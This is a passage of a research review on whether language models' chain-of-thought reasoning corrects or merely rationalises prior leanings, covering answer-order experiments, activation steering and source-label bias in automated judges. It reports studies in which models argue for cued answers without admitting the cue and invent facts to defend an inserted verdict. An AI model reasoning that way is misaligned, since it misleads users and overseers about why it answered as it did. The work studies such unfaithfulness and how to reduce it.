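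Wan and colleagues try to explain OLMo2's results using the total probability that a model gives all the options before rescaling. They define a low total with high entropy as a sign that no option looks plausible. But they interpret OLMo2's low totals as a sign that several options look equally likely, which contradicts their definition.

### Why reasoning helps mathematics more than common sense

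Of the original five tasks, all three models gained most on AQuA, and this part of the result is well established. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (*To CoT or not to CoT?*, 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons between chain of thought and direct answers from 110 papers. Chain of thought raised performance by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, performance averaged 56.8 with chain of thought and 56.1 without. Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern.

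Wan and colleagues attribute the difference to priors, which matter more in questions about everyday life than in algebra. Sprague and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that writing out steps helps a model calculate. On MMLU, a broad exam-style test, as much as 95% of the total gain from chain of thought came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the model's output. They also split mathematical and logical problems into planning (such as turning the problem into equations) and execution (working them out). Chain of thought helped mainly with execution, and a model did better still when it wrote the plan and passed it to a conventional solver program.

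Answering a typical CommonsenseQA question involves no step-by-step procedure. One question asks where a revolving door also serves as a security measure, with the options bank, library, department store, mall and New York. A model either connects such a door with banks or doesn't, so intermediate steps have no partial results to store.

Reasoning can also improve accuracy more where direct answers are often wrong, because there are more errors to fix and fewer right answers to spoil. On AQuA, Mistral's direct answers were barely better than guessing, with almost four wrong answers for every right one. On CommonsenseQA, it had fewer than one wrong answer for every two right ones.

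The two explanations make different predictions for models that have similar priors but differ in how well they reason. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) provides such a comparison, using the same entropy measure as Wan and colleagues. On 230 analytical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 34% when answering directly and 36% after reasoning. QwQ-32B, a model of the same size trained to reason at length, improved from 40% to 93%. Across the whole LSAT, average entropy was 0.26 for both ordinary instruction-tuned models and reasoning models, though the match may not be exact for these questions. The ability to work through the problem could evidently explain the difference of about 50 points between the two models' gains, but it is hard to see how prior strength could.

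Even the reasoning models gained little or nothing on common-sense questions. QwQ-32B gained 3 points on CommonsenseQA, and Qwen3-32B lost 1. Both started at about 85%, which left limited room for improvement.

Later results show that thinking before answering can improve factual recall as well as mathematics. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested recall of single facts that need no chain of inference, such as where the band Oasis played its first show. It found that, among facts Gemini-3-Pro had stored, thinking improved recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, rose from 20.1% without reasoning to 41.4% with it. However, *Post-Reasoning* (2026) cites a benchmark that found little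 or no benefit from extra thinking on simple factual and general-knowledge questions. These findings are compatible if thinking helps where a direct answer often fails, because a model that recalls a fact immediately has nothing to gain.

Priors may still have an effect, but the gap between algebra and common sense is poor evidence of it, since calculation and room for improvement would produce the gap anyway.

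### Changing the leaning inside the model

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) manipulated models' priors, which Wan and colleagues had only observed. They did this by altering the activations, the numbers that represent a model's internal state as it processes text. They used five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and four tasks with two options each: spotting anachronisms, checking logical deductions, judging social behaviour and saying whether a sentence about sport was plausible.

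They recorded the activations at the last point before the model began to reason, then averaged them separately for questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and "no". The difference between the averages gives a direction:

w = average activations before "yes" − average activations before "no"

For new questions, the researchers measured how closely the model's activations lined up with the direction w and used this to predict the answer it would give after reasoning. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored between 0.81 and 1.00 on three of the tasks, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction. Reasoning also tended to help most on logical deduction, where Gemma 2 9B's accuracy rose from 65.4% to 89.6%. So the model's answer could often be predicted before it reasoned, but less reliably when it needed the reasoning to find the answer.

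Cox and colleagues then added a multiple of the direction w to the activations while the model wrote, pushing it towards the answer it had not given. This flipped answers more often than an equally large push in an unrelated direction. In one example, a model had correctly judged a sentence about Lionel Messi implausible. When pushed, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and judged the sentence plausible. In other cases the premises stayed true but the model drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them, so a prior can act on either the premises or the inference.

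Because the questions stayed the same, this is stronger evidence than a correlation. But Cox and colleagues pushed the model at every word, including the answer itself, so the push may have changed some answers directly rather than through the rationale. An artificial push can also be much stronger than any natural leaning.

Cox and colleagues also tested how firmly the early answer was fixed. Replacing the rationale with dots changed the answer in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models didn't need most of their rationales. But when the researchers substituted a rationale containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer, every model switched more than half the time on anachronisms, where the early answer had been almost perfectly readable. An answer can therefore be present before the reasoning and still change because of it. Similarly, the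 confident readers changed their answers to follow another model's rationale about half the time on CommonsenseQA.

### Models trained to reason

Wan and colleagues left out models that reason at length and reconsider as they go, which might escape their first leaning more easily. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that reasoning changed the first answer almost as often in two reasoning models (24%) as in three instruction-tuned ones (25%). When the reasoning models changed an answer, they more often changed it to the right one. The probability Qwen3-32B assigned to its final answer usually stayed flat while it reasoned, except on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

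A third group of models changed their answers far more often, in 65% of cases. These were smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on the reasoning of its larger model R1. The higher rate doesn't show that they are more open-minded, because their direct answers were often too poor to serve as estimates of a prior. On CommonsenseQA, their direct answers scored 19% to 20%, which is chance, while those of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a close relative of the largest of them, scored 87%. The DeepSeek models probably had the knowledge but couldn't use it when forced to answer without reasoning.

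How early a model effectively settles on an answer depends on the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from their activations as they reasoned. They compared it with another language model that could read only the text so far. On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, the classifier could predict the answer from the start, well before the other model could predict it from the text. On GPQA, both predictors began near chance and improved as the reasoning went on. Stopping the model once the classifier was confident shortened the text by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA, with similar accuracy. Much of the reasoning on MMLU, the easier benchmark, was therefore redundant, though the similar accuracy suggests it did little harm.

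A leaning can also affect what a reasoning model does. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) predicted from activations whether such models would call an external tool, sometimes before the models had written any reasoning. Altering the activations flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and test, and the reasoning often justified the new decision. Cox and colleagues had little success flipping answers in the one reasoning model they tested, so the effect may depend on the model, the method or the kind of choice.

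The persistence of errors is the closest parallel to the questions in Wan and colleagues' work on which a model was confidently wrong. In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, Shen and Yao (2026) measured how often a model whose first answer was wrong chose the same wrong option after full reasoning. Qwen3-8B did so on 26% of these questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, 36% in DetectBench, which tests the use of implicit evidence, and 62% in MuSR, a set of story puzzles. The figures for an 80-billion-parameter model from the same family were 32%, 35% and 59%, so size didn't clearly help. Qwen3-8B was right on 60% of MuSR questions after reasoning, and repeated first mistakes would make up about two-thirds of its remaining errors. But MuSR offers fewer wrong options than MMLU-Pro, so two separate mistakes are more likely to be the same.

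As with Mistral, a repeated mistake may come from a shared gap in knowledge. Another of Shen and Yao's results is evidence against the idea that the model simply sticks to its first answer. They took cases where Qwen3-8B was confident in one answer partway through its reasoning but gave another at the end, then asked the model to choose between the two without telling it which came first. It picked the later answer more than 95% of the time. When only the earlier answer was right, it chose that one in none of the MuSR cases and 7% of the MMLU-Pro cases.

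### The trouble with direct answers

All of these comparisons need a direct answer that contains no reasoning. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) describes one way to get such an answer from a reasoning model, by inserting the end-of-thinking marker before the model generates any reasoning. The researchers collected 64 of these answers per question to measure the prior as a distribution over answers instead of a single guess. However, the DeepSeek models show that a forced answer can be much worse than the model's knowledge would allow.

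Asking for a direct answer has the opposite fault, because models may reason anyway. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, told 29 open models to give only the final answer. On two sets of mathematics problems, 43% of the replies still ran past 16 tokens (words or pieces of words), and about two-thirds of these long replies contained reasoning. The researchers also tested a forced answer, which they began for the model and cut off after a few words. On competition mathematics, chain of thought improved the score of Qwen4-Max, the most accurate model they tested, by 2.7 points over the requested direct answer and by 16.0 points over the forced answer.

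The choice of method can even change which model seems to benefit more, and it reversed the order in about one pair of models in five. Wan and colleagues avoided hidden reasoning by reading the probabilities of the options without having the model write anything. Their gains are therefore closer to the forced kind and harder to compare with the many published gains that rest on a simple request. The choice of method may also matter for OLMo2, which had the lowest direct score of the three models on CommonsenseQA and the highest score after reasoning. OLMo2 may have overcome a weak prior, or its direct answers may have understated its knowledge.

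Repeating the study on the best current models would be difficult because, as Ariel and colleagues note, the flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users switch reasoning off. A researcher has to ask for a direct answer or write the beginning of one for the model.

### Asking other models

If a model's mistakes persist when it reasons, a second opinion should come from a different model. Shen and Yao built a system that consults three models from other developers when a model's midway answer differs from its final one. The three models answer the question without seeing either answer, and their votes decide the result. Across seven benchmarks, this raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy from 72.5% to 75.0% but used 2.6 times as much text. On the disputed questions from one set that requires combining facts, a panel of three fresh runs of Qwen3-8B was right 19% of the time,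 compared with 54% for the outside models.

Some of that advantage may reflect the panel's ability more than its independence, since it included a 70-billion-parameter model. The gains were smaller when the starting model was the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model, at 2.5 points on MuSR and 1.1 on MMLU-Pro. The trigger also misses the cases that matter most for preconception bias, in which a model picks a wrong option early and keeps it. Its midway and final answers then agree, so the system doesn't consult the other models.

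## Whether the label or the explanation should come first

If the model writes the label first (predict-then-explain), a bad rationale can't affect the label, but the model may then justify a wrong label. Explain-then-predict puts the rationale first, so good reasoning can correct a label the model would otherwise get wrong, but a skewed rationale can also lead it to replace a right label with a wrong one.

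Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, showed both risks with LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model. Such a model can fill in words in any order, so an experimenter can fix one part of the output and let the model complete the rest. The model had to decide whether supplied evidence supported or refuted each of 500 real-world claims. When Devasier inserted the wrong verdict, the model defended it in 56% of cases, mostly through faulty logic and sometimes by inventing facts. For example, one claim gave the correct date of Amy Coney Barrett's confirmation to the US Supreme Court. The evidence contained no dates, but to defend "refuted" the model wrote that the confirmation had taken place a month earlier. In the other 44% of cases, the model's justification contradicted the inserted verdict and supported the right one.

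Devasier then gave the model justifications from this test, with telltale words such as "true" masked, and asked only for the verdict. Accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 97.1% when the justifications came from human fact-checkers. The fact-checkers' justifications explained a verdict already known to be correct, so they may have made it easy to guess. Still, a bad rationale clearly lowers label accuracy more when it comes before the label.

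A model may decide on a label before it writes the explanation, even when the explanation comes first on the page. LLaDA settled on a verdict within its first few steps even when the prompt asked for the justification first. Something similar happens in models that write from left to right. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, interrupted Qwen3-4B after each sentence of its reasoning and made it answer. Across all their tasks, the answer changed at some point in only 32% of cases, though on multiple-choice questions it changed in about half.

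### Comparing the two orders

Elbakian and Carton tested both orders on 300 items from each of five datasets. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro had to label each item and quote the passages that supported the label. All the prompts contained a few labelled examples. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | GPT-4, label only | GPT-4, label first | GPT-4, evidence first | Gemini, label only | Gemini, label first | Gemini, evidence first |
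|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 89.3 | 89.7 | 86.1 | 89.2 | 88.5 | 87.4 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 84.3 | 87.0 | 83.3 | 82.0 | 83.7 | 84.1 |
| WikiAttack (personal attacks) | 77.7 | 79.0 | 74.3 | 70.3 | 72.8 | 69.0 |
| Evidence Inference (medical treatments) | 80.9 | 87.0 | 88.8 | 76.7 | 83.9 | 83.1 |
| HealthFC (health claims) | 73.3 | 83.5 | 78.3 | 78.7 | 80.9 | 81.9 |

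Requiring evidence raised accuracy by 2 to 10 points on Evidence Inference and HealthFC, with both models and in both orders, but made little difference on the other three datasets. GPT-4 did significantly better with the label first on MultiRC, SciFact and HealthFC, while Gemini showed no significant difference between the orders on any dataset. The paper's introduction says that order does not matter, which fits Gemini but not GPT-4. Both models are now old, and the result may not hold for current ones.

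Quotations that come after a label can't have improved it, so something else about the prompt must have produced the gains with the label first. The examples may have helped by showing the model what to look for, since in these conditions they seem to have included evidence that people had marked. Some of the apparent benefit of reasoning from evidence may therefore not come from reading the evidence before answering.

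GPT-4 did better with evidence first on only one dataset, Evidence Inference, and that comparison is the least reliable. Elbakian and Carton's evidence-first figures exclude items for which the model returned no quotation that appeared in the document. GPT-4 failed this way on 40% of Evidence Inference items, so its 88.8% accuracy means 159 correct out of the remaining 179. Counting the failures as errors would lower its accuracy to 53%.

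WikiAttack, which consists of comments by Wikipedia editors, is the closest of the five datasets to toxicity labelling. Both models did about 4 to 5 points worse on it when asked for evidence first, though neither difference was significant. When GPT-4 chose the wrong label, it quoted on average 92% of the evidence that people had marked, but only 18% of what it quoted was marked evidence. People had marked evidence only in comments they considered attacks, so many of the errors were probably harmless comments in which GPT-4 had found something to quote. Asking for evidence before the label may suggest that there is an attack to find, much as asking a model to identify bias in an article leads it to identify some.

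Other direct comparisons found small or inconsistent effects. In Devasier's study, placing the justification before the verdict rather than after raised LLaMA 3.1 8B from 69.7% to 72.5% and LLaDA from 86.2% to 89.0%, but lowered Qwen3-8B from 89.5% to 88.0%. In *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models* (2025), Raganato, Peñaloza and colleagues tested 22 older models on yes/no logic questions about geometric figures. Accuracy was generally higher when the rationale came after the answer, but the difference was not significant.

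Qwen3-8B was a special case because Devasier had switched on its thinking mode. It reasoned at length before writing either the verdict or the justification, so both versions of the prompt were in a sense explain-then-predict. The same is true of the many current models that always reason before replying, since that reasoning can affect the label even when the label comes first in the reply.

A single example in the prompt can also change the effect of order, as *FEANEL* (2025) found when GPT-4o classified and explained errors in school pupils' English essays. Without an example, explaining first improved the classifications but worsened the explanations. With one detailed example, explaining first was better on almost every measure, including explanation quality.

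### A large effect that was mostly a change of leaning

The largest differences come from Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*. They gave two vision-language models the same instructions in both orders, label first and explanation first. In one test, the models had to match a caption to one of two images that showed the same things in different arrangements. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B as percentages of 200 captions per row.

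| Correct image | Right, label first | Right, explanation first | Same answer in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first | 42.5 | 71.5 | 66.5 |
| The second | 82.5 | 55.5 | 71.5 |

Average accuracy was almost the same with the label first (62.5%) and with the explanation first (63.5%), although each row taken alone suggests a large effect. The order changed which image the model favoured. The following figures assume that every answer was usable. Where the first image was right, explaining first corrected 31% of the answers and corrupted 2%. Where the second was right, it corrected less than 1% and corrupted 28%. Almost every change was therefore towards the first image, whether or not it was correct. Unusable answers, which were more common with the explanation first, could account for some of the corruptions but not for the corrections.

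When the label came first, the model chose the second image about 70% of the time. This is a prior in the sense used here, since an image's position is no evidence about the caption. When the explanation came first, the model favored the first image instead, but less strongly. The other model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, chose the first image almost every time, whether the label or the explanation came first. It was therefore right about 95% of the time when the first image was correct and 1% of the time when it wasn't.

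Qwen2.5-VL was better at judging whether an image contradicted a sentence when it gave its explanation first. Its F1 score for contradictions was 79.2 with the explanation first and 52.1 with the label first. LLaVA did better with the label first, scoring 75.6, compared with 62.4 with the explanation first. After training on examples in both orders, each model's scores for the two orders were within 3 points of each other.

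### Reasoning first compared with no reasoning

Many more studies compare reasoning before the label with no reasoning. A direct answer is a fair but inexact substitute for label-first output, because asking for a later explanation can affect the label. Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *TextReasoningBench*, tested seven strategies on five text classification datasets. The strategies included direct answers, chain of thought, a vote among several chains, one very long chain, and a tree search that keeps the highest-scoring of several lines of reasoning. The abstract mentions ten models, but the model list and results contain nine, four small and five large.

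Guo and colleagues report that chain of thought and voting typically add 1 to 3 points on large models, but their detailed results are less favourable to plain chain of thought. The table shows the change from the direct answer, averaged over the five large models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-Max). Changes are in points of macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores across labels.

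| Dataset | Kind of task | Chain of thought | Vote among chains | Long chain | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topics) | Factual | +0.8 | +1.2 | +1.4 | −6.6 |
| TREC-QC (question types) | Factual | +1.0 | +1.1 | +0.1 | −9.8 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | Subjective | −0.2 | +0.3 | +0.3 | −4.4 |
| SemEval-2018 (irony) | Subjective | −0.4 | +0.2 | +2.4 | −0.6 |
| iSarcasmEval (sarcasm) | Subjective | +1.3 | +2.4 | +5.1 | +2.6 |

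Across the 25 pairings of a large model with a dataset, chain of thought added an average of 0.5 points and improved results in 15 of them. The changes ranged from a loss of 4.6 points for Gemini on irony to a gain of 6.9 for DeepSeek on sarcasm. Guo and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps more on subjective tasks. For large models, this is true of long chains on irony and sarcasm, but most of the gain came from DeepSeek and Kimi, while Gemini and Qwen3-Max scored lower on both tasks. Tree search did the most harm on factual tasks, where it lowered DeepSeek's score on news topics by about 16 points. It hardly affected GPT-5.2.

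The small models' sarcasm results say more about priors. The next table gives their accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 28.6 | 50.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.1 | 58.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 55.5 | 55.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.5 | 56.2 |

Gemma's 29% accuracy when it answered directly is far worse than guessing between two labels, so it must have heavily overused one of them. Reasoning brought four models with very different direct answers to between 50% and 59%. If their reasoning had mainly justified their initial leanings, most of those differences would have remained. But moving away from an initial leaning did not always improve accuracy. Llama had by far the best direct answers, and reasoning lowered its accuracy by 21 points. This may be because a model that checks a tweet for sarcasm step by step tends to find some, though Guo and colleagues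 don't report which kinds of error increased.

### When the format of the explanation is the problem

An explanation can also reduce accuracy because it is hard to write. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) showed four models a few labelled images of each class and asked them to classify a new image. The models gave either a label alone or one of four kinds of explanation followed by a label. Average accuracy fell from 93.8% with the label alone to 90.1% when the explanation had to be written as axioms in description logic, a formal language for defining categories.

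Plain-language explanations lowered accuracy by less than 0.2 points, so the fall with axioms is weak evidence against explanations in general. Most of that fall came from one small model, Qwen3 VL 8B, which dropped from 95.1% to 83.0%. The average of the other three models fell by less than a point. A separate judge model gave Qwen's axioms close to the lowest possible score for mentioning what was in the image, which suggests that the drop came from difficulty with the notation rather than bias toward a favoured label. LLaMA 4 Scout was an exception to the general decline on images of textures, where it improved from 76.4% with the label alone to 86.1% with axioms, a difference of seven images out of 72.

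The opposite happens when the explanation does the work of finding the answer. Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025), in *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, had five models imitate a logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

class = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈ > 0, otherwise 0

With five worked examples in the prompt, the models' answers were right 46% to 52% of the time, which is about chance, while their explanations reached the right class 99% to 100% of the time. The models generated answers and explanations in separate requests, so a model writing an explanation had no earlier answer to justify. In each explanation, the model listed the eight products, kept a running total and ended with a class, but it had to give the answer without any of those steps.

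After training on the task, Mistral 7B got only 55.5% of its answers right, but this rose to 100% when it also learned to write a short version of the calculation before answering. The weights were random, so no belief about the subject could have favoured either class. Putting the reasoning first helped here because the models couldn't do the sum in one step.

The same dependence lets errors in the reasoning pass into the answer. In a related task, Cahlik and colleagues randomly reversed some of the intermediate decisions in Llama 3 8B's reasoning, and almost all the changes carried over into both the answers and the explanations.

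### What an order effect says about preconception bias

A difference in accuracy between the two orders shows that order matters for that model and prompt, but it doesn't identify the cause. Changing the order also changes whether the model can calculate before answering, how many outputs are unusable, and which label it gives most often by default. Any of these can raise or lower accuracy, even if the model didn't choose evidence to fit a label it already favoured.

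Finding no difference between the orders doesn't rule out the bias either. If one leaning determines both the rationale and the label, the label will be the same whether it comes before or after the rationale. LLaVA gave the same answer in both orders for 98.7% of the captions that belonged to the second image but was right on only 0.8% of them, although Liang and colleagues treat such agreement as a sign that explanations are faithful. Disagreement is also ambiguous, because a rationale that influences the label should sometimes change it.

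The order can also change individual answers with little effect on overall accuracy, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. On the easier questions of a visual question-answering set, Qwen2.5-VL scored 87.8% with the label first and 86.2% with the explanation first, but 8.5% of its answers differed between the two orders.

A better test would change the favoured label as well as the order. An experimenter could add a cue towards "toxic" or "not toxic" to the same comment and ask for the label first in half the trials. If the cue shifted the labels more when the explanation came first, writing the rationale would be strengthening the leaning. If it shifted them less, reasoning would be correcting it. None of these comparisons varied both. (A related safeguard for automated judges is to make them commit to their evidence before giving a verdict.)

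Cahlik and colleagues ask for the label and the explanation separately, which avoids having to choose an order. Disagreement between the two can flag an item for review. On the logistic regression task, this check would have caught every mistake that the trained Mistral made without reasoning, because its explanations were always right. But the check depends on the label and the explanation being independent. When the models based both on the same short piece of reasoning in a harder task, the two agreed at least 99.5% of the time, even though 12% to 29% of the answers were wrong.

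## How a displayed source label changes a judge's verdict and reasons

An experimenter can use the prompt to bias a model toward an answer. In some of the prompts in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023), the user suggested an answer, and in others the correct option in every worked example was "(A)". In their chains of thought, the models tended to argue for the suggested answer, or for "(A)", without mentioning the suggestion or the pattern.

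Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, went from three kinds of cue to nine, using GPT-3.5. On a question about oil spills, the model normally reasoned that a spill reduces the nutrients available to plants. When the prompt pointed to a different option, it reasoned that oil breaks down and increases them. The cues always pointed to a wrong option, and the researchers measured their effect as a difference:

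biased reasoning rate = P(wrong option | cue towards it) − P(same option | no cue)

The rate was 23 points for a user's suggestion, 33 when the researchers inserted a wrong answer as if the model had already given it, and 67 when the prompt contained a written argument for the wrong option. They also read 1,040 responses that followed a cue. For most kinds of cue, no response mentioned it, and for user suggestions 4% did. The bias in many of the rationales would have been hard to detect by checking their logic. On MMLU, 27.2% of GPT-3.5's responses were biased but coherent, meaning that the steps were valid and supported the answer.

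One remedy trains the model to reason as if the cue were absent. The model first answers a question without a cue. The researchers then suggest a randomly chosen option and train the model to give its original reasoning anyway, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. This training cut the effect of suggestions from 23 points to 3, while the same amount of training without suggestions cut it only to 16. The average effect of the eight kinds of cue left out of the training fell from 43 points to 27. But the model learns to reproduce its own reasoning without the suggestion, so any bias it already had remains.

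Chen and colleagues' *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) found that reasoning models also rarely revealed the hints that had clearly influenced their answers.

### Two summaries and five sets of labels

Automated judges often see such cues, for example the name of the system that produced a text. *BiasScope* (2026) lists "compassion fade" as a known bias, in which judges assess identical text differently when a well-known model's name replaces an anonymous one. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple test how source labels affect both the verdict and the reasons. Their five judges are open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

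Each judge read a document and two summaries of it, then chose the better summary or declared a tie. The researchers ran 1,000 comparisons under each of these conditions:

- Hidden: the summaries had no source labels.
- True: the labels said which summary came from a language model and which from traditional software that extracts sentences from the document.
- Swapped: the same two labels changed places.
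- Placebo: each summary had a credible-looking badge that carried no information.
- Corrected: the judge saw swapped labels, gave a verdict, then saw the true labels and could revise it.

A language model's summary may be better than one extracted by traditional software, so the cleanest test of the labels' effect uses two summaries by the same language model. In this test, the "true" condition labels summary 1 as the language model's and summary 2 as the traditional software's, although the language model wrote both. Two people compared 100 of these pairs, and one judged 94 to be ties and the other 92.

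The label-directed shift is the increase in verdicts for the summary that the label favours, which the researchers take to be the one labelled as a language model's:

label-directed shift = max(0, share choosing it with labels − share choosing it with labels hidden)

The table shows the percentage of verdicts in which each judge chose summary 1 when it gave a brief explanation but no structured reasoning.

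| Judge | Hidden | True | Swapped | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 54 | 100 | 80 | 96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47 | 86 | 76 | 68 |
| Mistral-7B | 55 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46 | 75 | 75 | 23 |
| Zephyr-7B | 51 | 100 | 100 | 92 |

The judges split their choices almost evenly when the labels were hidden, but shifted heavily towards summary 1 when shown the "true" labels. Tapwal and colleagues report shifts ranging from 0.29 for Qwen to 0.51 for Gemma, although their own counts give 0.46 for Gemma.

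The swapped column makes this harder to interpret. If the judges were following the words "language model", they should have chosen summary 2 more often when it had that label. Gemma chose summary 1 less often by 20 points and Llama by 10. The other three judges, Mistral, Qwen and Zephyr, didn't change. Displaying labels evidently changed the verdicts, but for those three judges it didn't matter which summary had which label.

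Labels of any kind may have strengthened a preference for whichever summary came first. The researchers say they randomised the order, which should have cancelled such a preference. If they did, neither the position nor the label explains why the judges kept choosing summary 1. The shifts they calculated for swapped labels don't help explain it either, because they don't match the counts. For example, they report that Qwen with structured reasoning shifted by 0.666 towards the summary favoured by the swapped label, but the counts show its choices of that summary falling from 10.4% to 4.2%.

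A judge that followed the label might have had some reason to. When these judges compared real language-model summaries with real extracted ones, they preferred the language model's at least 97% of the time. Given that record, the source is weak evidence of quality when two texts are hard to tell apart, but it doesn't justify choosing one summary 100% of the time when people see a tie.

### Why structured reasoning did not help

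The researchers tried asking the judges to assess accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. The next table, calculated from their counts, shows the label-directed shift in percentage points under the "true" labels for three ways of judging, and how often the structured judges declared a tie.

| Judge | Shift, direct verdict | Shift, structured | Shift, locked evidence | Structured ties, labels hidden (%) | Structured ties, "true" labels (%) |
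|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 46.0 | 58.3 | 0.5 | 84.0 | 21.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.0 | 55.0 | 0.5 | 80.4 | 19.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 45.0 | 71.4 | 0.0 | 71.0 | 7.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.0 | 69.9 | 1.0 | 72.8 | 10.3 |
| Zephyr-7B | 49.0 | 66.3 | 0.1 | 73.5 | 12.8 |

Structured reasoning raised the shift for every judge, to 0.714 for Mistral. Part of the increase arose because the structured judges chose summary 1 less often when labels were hidden, so their rate could rise further. They started at 10% to 21% and could rise by 79 to 90 percentage points. The direct judges never declared a tie, so they started at about half and could rise by only 45 to 54 points. As a fraction of the possible rise, the structured shift was larger than the direct shift only for Qwen.

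The ties are more informative. The structured judges agreed with the human readers on most pairs when the labels were hidden. When the labels were shown, the judges picked a winner in 78% to 92% of pairs, and they did much the same when the labels were swapped. If a tie is the right answer for nearly all these pairs, showing the labels eliminated most of the judges' accuracy, regardless of why they chose summary 1.

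However, the structured judges may not have reasoned before deciding. The paper describes notes and scores that precede the verdict, but the printed prompt puts the verdict first, followed by two to four sentences of explanation. If the judges followed that format, the method was predict-then-explain with a list of criteria, and the result is poor evidence about reasoning that comes before a verdict.

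In a further test, both summaries were the same text under different labels, and the judges declared a tie 97.6% to 98.7% of the time. The paper doesn't specify which judging method this test used. A judge may need some small difference between two texts to find a reason to prefer one, which would explain why labels swayed verdicts on paraphrases much more than on exact copies.

### Locking the evidence before the verdict

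The more successful remedy, which Tapwal and colleagues call Proof-Before-Preference, separates collecting evidence from judging it:

1. The judge writes a short note on each summary for each of the four criteria, quoting the passages that support it. It may not give a score or a verdict.
2. The notes are locked, so the judge can't edit them or add evidence later.
3. Using only the notes, the judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion.
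4. The scores are added up, normally with equal weights, to produce the verdict, and a one-sentence justification has to refer to the notes.

Locking the evidence almost eliminated the shift, which was at most 1 point for any judge. The judges declared ties in 82% to 94% of comparisons whether the labels were hidden, "true", swapped or replaced by badges. The method also reduced the effect of cues inside the text. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant sentences, the shift towards it was 4 to 11 points for direct verdicts, 9 to 14 for structured ones and 0 to 2 with locked evidence. Rewriting a summary in a more confident tone had nearly the same effects.

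The printed prompt shows the labels beside the summaries while the judge writes its notes, so a leaning could affect which passages it quotes, and the lock would then preserve that selection. The procedure still prevents the judge from choosing a winner first and looking for support afterwards. Hiding the labels until the notes are finished would be safer, and where nobody needs the labels, leaving them out is simpler.

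A bigger gap in the evidence is that almost every test pair was close to a tie. A judge that always answered "tie" would show no label-directed shift and would look better than any of the judges tested. Adding up whole-number scores on four criteria may also produce ties by hiding small differences. The researchers acknowledge that their method makes judges abstain more on close pairs. To show that it improves judging, they would need to test pairs with a known winner and check that the locked judges still pick it when the label favors the other option.

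Locking the evidence also seems to help in the correction test. After seeing swapped labels and then the true ones, judges changed 76% to 85% of their direct verdicts but only 5% to 22% of those based on locked evidence. Tapwal and colleagues attribute the changes to the labels' influence, but that doesn't fit Mistral's results. Under swapped labels, Mistral always chose summary 1, which the corrected labels also favoured. If the correction test used the same comparisons, each of Mistral's changes went against the corrected label. It may have treated the correction as a sign that its answer was wrong. Similarly, Chua and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 abandoned half of its correct answers when asked "Are you sure?"

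### Measuring whether the reasons follow the label

Tapwal and colleagues also tried to measure changes in the explanations when the verdict stayed the same. They converted each explanation into an embedding, the list of numbers that a sentence encoder produces, and compared the one written under swapped labels with the one written under hidden labels:

explanation drift = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

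Drift is 0 when the embeddings point the same way and 1 when they point in opposite directions. The paper reports average drift of about 0.75 to 0.81, which by this formula requires cosine similarities of −0.50 to −0.62. Two explanations of the same verdict on the same pair of summaries should share most of their content, so their embeddings seem unlikely to be closer to opposite than to unrelated. The drift figures for the padded summaries, 0.08 to 0.28, are much more plausible. The higher figures may be on a different scale.

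Even a correct drift score would need a baseline, because a small change to a prompt can alter a model's wording for reasons unrelated to sources. The comparison should therefore include explanations written under neutral labels such as "A" and "B".

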